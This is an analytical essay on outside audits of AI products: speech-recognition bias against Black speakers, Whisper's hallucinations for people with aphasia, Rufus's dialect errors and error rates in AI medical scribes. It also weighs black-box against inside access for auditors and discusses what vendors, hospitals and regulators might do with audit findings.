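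The auditors began with questions that Amazon had published as examples. They used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists, to rewrite the questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made versions in lower case, without punctuation and with typing errors. This gave 720 prompts, spread evenly over the dialects and levels of formality, and the auditors marked every answer by hand.

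Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard American English. Many of these errors came from leaving out the verb "to be", which is common in African American and Singaporean English. When a question about a product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong (6%). When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it got 25 of 36 wrong (69%), searching for other products instead of answering. The questions were otherwise identical, so the missing verb must have triggered the failures.

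However, these prompts come from a program that applies rules, not from people who speak the dialects. Harvey and colleagues write that such prompts can show bias against text in African American English, but not against Black Americans. Many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals, so the audit had little chance of finding a problem with that dialect. The researchers would rather use questions from real speakers, but many outside auditors cannot afford to collect them.

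They also built an imitation of Rufus by giving GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. They could test this imitation automatically on 1,620 prompts. On identical prompts, the imitation and the original agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to ask for clarification or say they lacked information. But the imitation had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the auditors could not test whether its answers were correct.

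Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, argue that audits of speech need the same kind of control. In recordings, speakers from different groups use different words, styles and equipment, so "a measured gap cannot be assigned to the voice itself". They had a speech synthesiser read 120 texts in 24 voices and ten styles, and used some of the resulting audio to test two closed products. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 correctly answered 93.8% of questions about the texts for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 94.6% and 89.8%.

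Shamsaie and Modarressi's objection applies to part of the 2020 study, which compared identical phrases but did not control for region or recording equipment. It is weaker against the aphasia audit, because unusual words and pauses are part of the disorder. Giving everyone the same text in a synthetic voice would remove much of what that audit set out to measure. Shamsaie and Modarressi also acknowledge that a gap may partly reflect how their one synthesiser imitates an accent. They tested both products only from outside, so their argument supports better test inputs rather than inside access.

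### Knowing who is affected

Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to. Speech archives usually record this, but a hospital that assesses its own patients may not have it in time. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such delays. They used the time-stamped records of 5.3 million adults at more than 1,000 American primary-care practices to reconstruct what an early assessment of racial differences would have found. The study did not test an AI product.

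Race data arrived late for 73% of patients. An assessment of the first quarter of 2018, done as soon as the quarter ended, would have lacked race data for 41% of patients. Patients whose race data arrived late were on average older and less healthy, and more of them were white, so early figures usually understated how common a condition or test was.

Whether this distorts a comparison between groups A and B depends on whether the errors cancel out:

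Disparity error = (final rate for A − final rate for B) − (early rate for A − early rate for B)

Early figures for a common diabetes blood test were about 5.3 percentage points too low for both white and Black patients, so the gap between them barely changed. Early figures for electrocardiograms were 5.0 points too low for Asian and Pacific Islander patients but 1.1 points too low for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, so the gap between those two groups was off by 3.9 points.

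Errors could be larger in smaller areas. In Arkansas, an early assessment would have found almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the full data showed a gap of more than five points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than ten points.

Estimating each patient's race from name and address, a standard remedy, significantly reduced the error in the gaps for only three of the six health measures. Gosciak and colleagues also warn that providers could exploit the delays to get a more favourable result. Seeing inside an AI model would not help with these problems, because they come from the records about people.

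### The case for inside access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need much more than the ability to send queries. They want auditors to have "white-box" access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

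Their case is strong when an auditor wants to show that a failure does not occur. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule one out. If an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics, sample conversations that show no change are weak evidence that it doesn't. It would be stronger evidence if the model's internal activity contained no trace of the user's politics. For the same reason, the finding that rival products had no hallucinations on 187 segments is weak evidence that they never hallucinate.

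Casper and his co-authors also point out that a product may combine a model with filters and other parts, and that an outsider sees only their combined output. Rufus, for example, combines a language model with a system that looks up product information. Harvey and colleagues suggest that training Rufus to handle missing verbs could improve it dramatically. They may be right, but their test cannot show whether the fault lies in the model or in how Rufus decides to start a search.

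Developers who don't know why a system failed can still train it on the examples it got wrong, but Casper and colleagues warn that this may not fix the underlying fault. Developers who know the test can also fix the test cases and little else. Testing on a new random sample therefore gives better evidence of improvement than retesting the known failures.

These arguments are convincing about causes and remedies. The 2020 study had to use public language models as stand-ins for the vendors' own and could only infer that the training data contained too little Black speech, which anyone with the data could have checked. Access to a model alone would not have been enough. OpenAI, for example, has published Whisper's weights but not its training data, so researchers can study how the model works but cannot confirm where "Thank you for watching!" came from.

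The arguments are much weaker when the question is whether a product fails and for whom. To find out how often Whisper makes up text for people with aphasia, an auditor needs recordings of their speech, reliable human transcripts and the product itself. Access to the model's weights would add little. Casper and colleagues accept that queries can reveal failures, and much of their concern is about rare failures and hidden abilities that ordinary tests miss. Koenecke's audits mostly estimate how often errors occur in fairly ordinary speech, which is easier to do from outside.

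Harvey and colleagues also have practical reasons for relying on queries, since outside auditors often cannot get any other access and independent auditors are better able to publish what they find. Queries also let outsiders check a fix they could not have designed. The auditors of Whisper did not know exactly what OpenAI had changed by December 2023, but they could see that 175 of the 187 segments no longer produced hallucinations.

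## What vendors, deployers and regulators should do with the findings

Koenecke and her co-authors have directed most of their requests to vendors, and have said less about what deployers and regulators should do. Outsiders can show that a product fails, but only its vendor can repair it. The deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, decides when to rely on it.

### Requests to vendors

On their 2020 poster, Koenecke and colleagues asked for regular fairness tests with public results. They also suggested studying the technical and regulatory progress in computer vision. Koenecke told Stanford News (2020) that the public should be able to expect American companies to make products that work for everyone in the country. The vendors did not disclose whether assistants such as Siri and Alexa used the versions the researchers tested, so a useful public report would also have to name the products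 it covers.

According to Scientific American, Koenecke suggested that vendors use the 2020 study as a preliminary benchmark and keep testing against it. That would be cheap and make progress easy to follow. But anyone can download the interviews with Black speakers, and a vendor that trains on them will get a good score that means little. By 2024 she was stressing the need for new data. In Healthcare Brew's *OpenAI’s transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said* (2024), she called for outside auditors to test transcription tools on non-native speakers and people with accents or speech disorders. She said they need recordings the model has never seen, which take time and money to find. She explained that unfamiliar questions bring out failures "more indicative of how the machine might behave in a real-world scenario".

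In a 2024 paper on Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues asked that users be told about hallucinations and that OpenAI involve people with aphasia and other underserved groups in designing its systems. They also asked OpenAI to make Whisper's default settings less random, and asked the wider speech-to-text community to find out what causes hallucinations and whom they affect most.

The request about randomness is the least convincing. Whisper's default randomness setting was already zero, and most of the affected segments had hallucinations in both of the auditors' runs. A more repeatable Whisper might print the same false sentence every time, and comparing two runs would not reveal the error.

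Koenecke also told Healthcare Brew that users could reduce hallucinations by trimming silence from their recordings. The evidence for this is mixed, since adding silence made no significant difference in the later editing experiment.

### Average accuracy and rare harm

In their 2024 paper, Koenecke and her co-authors leave open whether users should accept a system that is accurate on average but has a 1% chance of producing a potentially harmful hallucination.

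The 1% is too high for harmful hallucinations alone. About 1.2% of transcripts contained a hallucination, and the auditors judged 38% of those harmful, which makes about 0.46% of all transcripts. But a transcript in the audit was only about one sentence long. Suppose that a clinic records 1,000 visits of 100 sentences each, and that Whisper transcribes the resulting 100,000 sentences separately. At the rates of spring 2023:

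Harmful hallucinations = 100,000 × 0.012 × 0.38 = 456

If they fell at random, about 370 of the 1,000 visits would contain at least one. How many stay in the records depends on how many the doctors catch:

| Hallucination rate | Harmful hallucinations | Left if doctors catch 90% | Left if doctors catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in spring 2023 | 456 | 46 | 228 |
| One-tenth of that | 46 | 5 | 23 |

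Doctors may find hallucinations harder to catch than ordinary mistakes. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader can easily guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins". A made-up sentence about a patient's medication may contain no sign that it is wrong.

Whether 46 or 228 errors are acceptable depends on what the transcripts are for and what would replace them. Doctors who type notes from memory also make mistakes, so a fair comparison would need their error rate. Even 456 errors might be tolerable in captions on a cooking video. Whisper also hallucinated more often for speakers with aphasia, so they face more of the risk.

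People with aphasia may still want speech recognition. Five of the seven people Mei and colleagues surveyed used it often or frequently, and five said it worked moderately well for them. But all the participants were concerned when the researchers showed them examples of Whisper's hallucinations. This very small survey suggests that people can find speech recognition useful and still not want it used to write their medical records.

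### Nabla and other medical scribes

Medical transcription is the most worrying use that Koenecke's audits have drawn attention to. AI scribes record a consultation, turn it into text and draft the doctor's note. The Associated Press investigation *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a scribe that the company Nabla built on Whisper. Nabla estimated that the scribe had transcribed 7 million visits. Schellmann also co-wrote the 2024 audit, which the article uses as evidence, so the two sources are not independent.

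OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", but medical centres adopted tools based on it anyway. A warning to developers evidently isn't enough if doctors and patients never see it. OpenAI told the reporters that it continually studies how to reduce hallucinations and uses feedback in its updates. Nabla said it knew Whisper could hallucinate and that it was working on the problem. It had trained its version further on medical language and required clinicians to edit and approve each note, though it said that requirement could change.

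Neither reply included an error rate. Outsiders could not calculate one from past visits either, because Nabla erased the recordings for what it called "data safety reasons". Privacy is a serious reason to delete medical recordings, but without them a doctor can check the note only against memory. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". Nabla could have reduced the problem by keeping each recording until the doctor signed the note and asking some patients for permission to keep theirs for audits.

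The investigation does not show that a hallucination harmed a Nabla patient. The audit's 1.4% figure also cannot be applied to Nabla, because the company had changed the model and added a step that summarises the conversation.

Scribes have since spread widely. Good Morning America reported in early 2026 that experts estimated a third of American providers had access to one. In a survey of 598 British general practitioners, 40% were using them (Medical Economics, 2026).

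In *One note in three*, the most detailed recent count of errors, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. They collected 13,678 possible errors in 565 notes, kept the 5,898 that seemed important, and had two AI models try to refute each one. The 618 errors that remained affected 31.3% of the notes. Many concerned allergies and medication. In notes of telephone consultations, the scribes sometimes presented what the patient had said as the results of a physical examination.

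Some of the errors were invented names and dates, which a scribe connected to patient records might have got right. Excluding these lowers the share to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues also warn that such a figure depends as much on the counting method as on the scribes. The share is not comparable with Whisper's 1.4%, because a note covers a whole consultation and can contain drafting errors as well as transcription errors.

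The usual safeguard is a doctor's signature. Pollet, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) studied safety problems that clinicians at a large American hospital system had reported in their feedback on a scribe, including errors in medication and treatment. Clinicians catch some mistakes, but their reports can't include the ones they miss. Slides published by the National Academies give an illustrative example in which a doctor signs a note in five seconds between patients, and an error in the note then appears as confirmed history in the next AI summary. A signature given that quickly offers little protection against errors.

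### Whether to use AI at all

Koenecke told GESIS in 2023 that she would like more effort to go into finding uses where AI is "appropriate and clearly a value add". She credited her colleague Nikhil Garg with the wider idea that researchers should look for ways to increase benefits as well as share them fairly. For scribes, this means a hospital should establish the benefit before it asks how much risk is tolerable.

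The benefit of AI scribes looks modest so far. A study of 8,581 clinicians in five health systems, published in the medical journal *JAMA* and described by The American Bazaar (2026), used computer logs rather than doctors' own estimates and found only a small average saving in documentation time. Scribes may also change what doctors record. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) found that notes made with a scribe listed more psychiatric symptoms but were less likely to document what the doctor did about them. The study could not determine whether patients were worse off.

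The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 goes much further than Koenecke and urges patients to refuse AI scribes. It argues that scribes will serve some speakers worse than others, and there is good evidence for this. It also predicts that any time saved will go to seeing more patients instead of longer visits, though a hospital could avoid this by protecting that time.

Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, acknowledge that scribes save effort and reduce burnout, and call for audits of scribes already in use, much as medical devices are monitored after they go on sale. Auditors would collect speech from realistic groups of patients and clinicians, use several measures of error, and study what both need from a scribe.

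In the United States, AI scribes often avoid regulation by the Food and Drug Administration because they count as administrative tools rather than medical devices, according to Columbia Nursing's *Health Care's Rush to AI Scribes Risks Patient Safety, Researchers Warn*. Wighton (2026), in *AI scribes*, summarises an opinion article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that calls for regulatory approval before use and quality checks afterwards. Scribes probably need both, because approval would protect the first patients, whom later monitoring cannot help, but Whisper's behaviour changed greatly within months, so approval of one version would be little evidence about the next.

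### Voluntary reporting or a legal duty

In 2020, Sharad Goel, a co-author of that year's study, said the public cannot count on companies to regulate themselves. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* contrasted speech technology with other industries, where law or custom often requires manufacturers to explain what goes into their products. Koenecke's joint papers on Whisper and aphasia cite existing laws approvingly but do not propose new ones.

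The best case for voluntary action is that it can keep up with the technology, since engineers can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) argues that speech technology is probably too narrow a field for its own law and that industry standards would suit it better. Its proposed standards would require testing across dialects, ages, medical conditions and noise levels, much as Koenecke wants. Vendors have also adopted academic methods voluntarily before. Whisper's text-cleaning rules, for example, drew on the 2020 study. But such standards are lacking, according to the same paper, and vendors that test themselves can choose to publish only their best results.

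The case for a legal duty rests on what happens inside companies. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), which Koenecke co-wrote, draws on interviews from 2022 with 11 people who built recommender systems at seven technology companies, each serving more than a billion customers a year. The interviewees struggled to find time for fairness work and to communicate with legal, data and fairness teams. They also had trouble deciding what fairness meant when it affected sellers and buyers differently.

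Yan and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that companies may avoid testing for unfairness when no law requires it, because finding a problem could increase their legal liability. This is a strong argument against relying on goodwill, since a company that tests honestly takes on a risk that less careful competitors avoid. Requiring every vendor to test would remove that advantage, but it would not by itself give engineers more time or settle what they should measure. Also, 11 interviews about recommender systems can't show how common these problems are among makers of speech recognisers.

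### The laws that the papers cite

Koenecke and colleagues discuss the law mainly in connection with hiring, where companies may transcribe video interviews and use an AI tool to score candidates. They cite New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and argue that using biased speech-to-text software in hiring may violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. They think these laws can help protect applicants with aphasia.

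Audits under Local Law 144 compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, not by disability, so a tool could pass while rejecting everyone with aphasia. The ADA covers disability but does not require routine audits. It relies heavily on complaints, and an applicant may never learn that a faulty transcript lowered their score.

Mei and colleagues add that the EU AI Act mandates audits, though they cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal rather than the final law. The Act classes hiring tools as high-risk but generally lets their vendors do the required assessment themselves, which falls short of the outside testing Koenecke wants. Neither paper gives an example of any of these laws leading to a test of a speech recogniser.

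Mei and colleagues' main complaint is that anti-discrimination rules use broad categories such as race, sex and disability and so miss smaller groups. They mention the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which a group's selection rate is suspect if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose that a hiring tool accepts 60% of applicants without a disability. Among 100 disabled applicants, it accepts 54 of the 90 who have no speech disorder but only one of the ten with aphasia:

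All disabled applicants: 55% / 60% = 0.92

Applicants with aphasia: 10% / 60% = 0.17

The hiring tool passes easily if the auditor treats disability as one category, but it fails badly for people with aphasia. The problem with broad categories is smaller under the ADA, because one applicant can bring a claim without showing that disabled people as a whole did worse. Regulators can't require results for every small group, since a group of ten applicants is too small to give a reliable rate. They could instead require vendors to test the speech recogniser separately on recordings of people with speech disorders, who don't have to be job applicants.

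### Public bodies and hospitals as buyers

In *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Koenecke and other researchers who had worked with state agencies argued that buyers can demand evidence without waiting for a new law if they know what to ask for. They want governments to employ enough technical staff to be "smart buyers" of private services.

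The main example is a state agency that paid a marketing contractor to advertise social services online. The agency asked the researchers to make sure its campaigns were not making unequal participation worse. Breaking down the advertising figures by demographic group was technically simple, but the agency did not know that. It also didn't own the data, and the contractor was reluctant to do work outside its original commitments. When the researchers proposed an experiment, the contractor refused to add them to the advertising accounts.

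Poor documentation made matters worse. The name of one year-long campaign referred to a bidding method that the campaign did not use, and only one person on the contractor's team knew this. The researchers found out after months of analysis.

The article also describes a more serious failure in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Software in 29 states and Washington, DC, checked eligibility by household instead of by person, and 500,000 people, mostly children, temporarily lost their coverage. Koenecke and her co-authors say such errors last longer when agencies have nobody who can read the code or query the data.

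A buyer could write some protections into the contract, such as data ownership, results for each group and access for outside auditors. The article warns that nobody can specify everything in advance, so it emphasizes staff more than contracts. Its evidence comes mostly from the authors' own experience, and none of it concerns speech recognition. But hospitals have a similar problem. Kellie Owens, who studies population health at New York University, told Healthcare Brew that health systems have very little control over some AI tools because they did not build them. She wants each institution to monitor the tools' safety itself. The National Academies slides suggest that such monitoring can fail by producing dashboards that "no one has staff to act on".

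Vardit Ravitsky, president of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, told Healthcare Brew that it is legally and ethically unclear whether the model's maker, the hospital or the clinician should be held responsible for a harmful error. Until that is settled, each has a reason to leave the checking to the others.

### Do audits lead to repairs?

The best evidence that vendors can reduce these errors comes from face analysis, the field that the 2020 poster recommended studying. In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested systems from the three companies named in "Gender Shades". Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group. The comparison suggests that public criticism helped, although the companies were not chosen at random and may have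 differed in other ways.

Koenecke's audits have led to no comparably clear result. HKS Spotlight's *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition Systems* lists 44 news stories about the 2020 study and says the researchers advised groups that contacted them. It does not mention a fix by any of the five vendors.

Publicity about the audit cannot explain Whisper's improvement, because the update that probably removed most of the known hallucinations came in late November 2023, before Koenecke and her co-authors first posted their paper in February 2024. When Scott and colleagues tested 2022 systems from four of the five vendors in the 2020 study, Apple's and Google's still had a racial gap. IBM's did not, but the test cannot show whether the 2020 study contributed to that.
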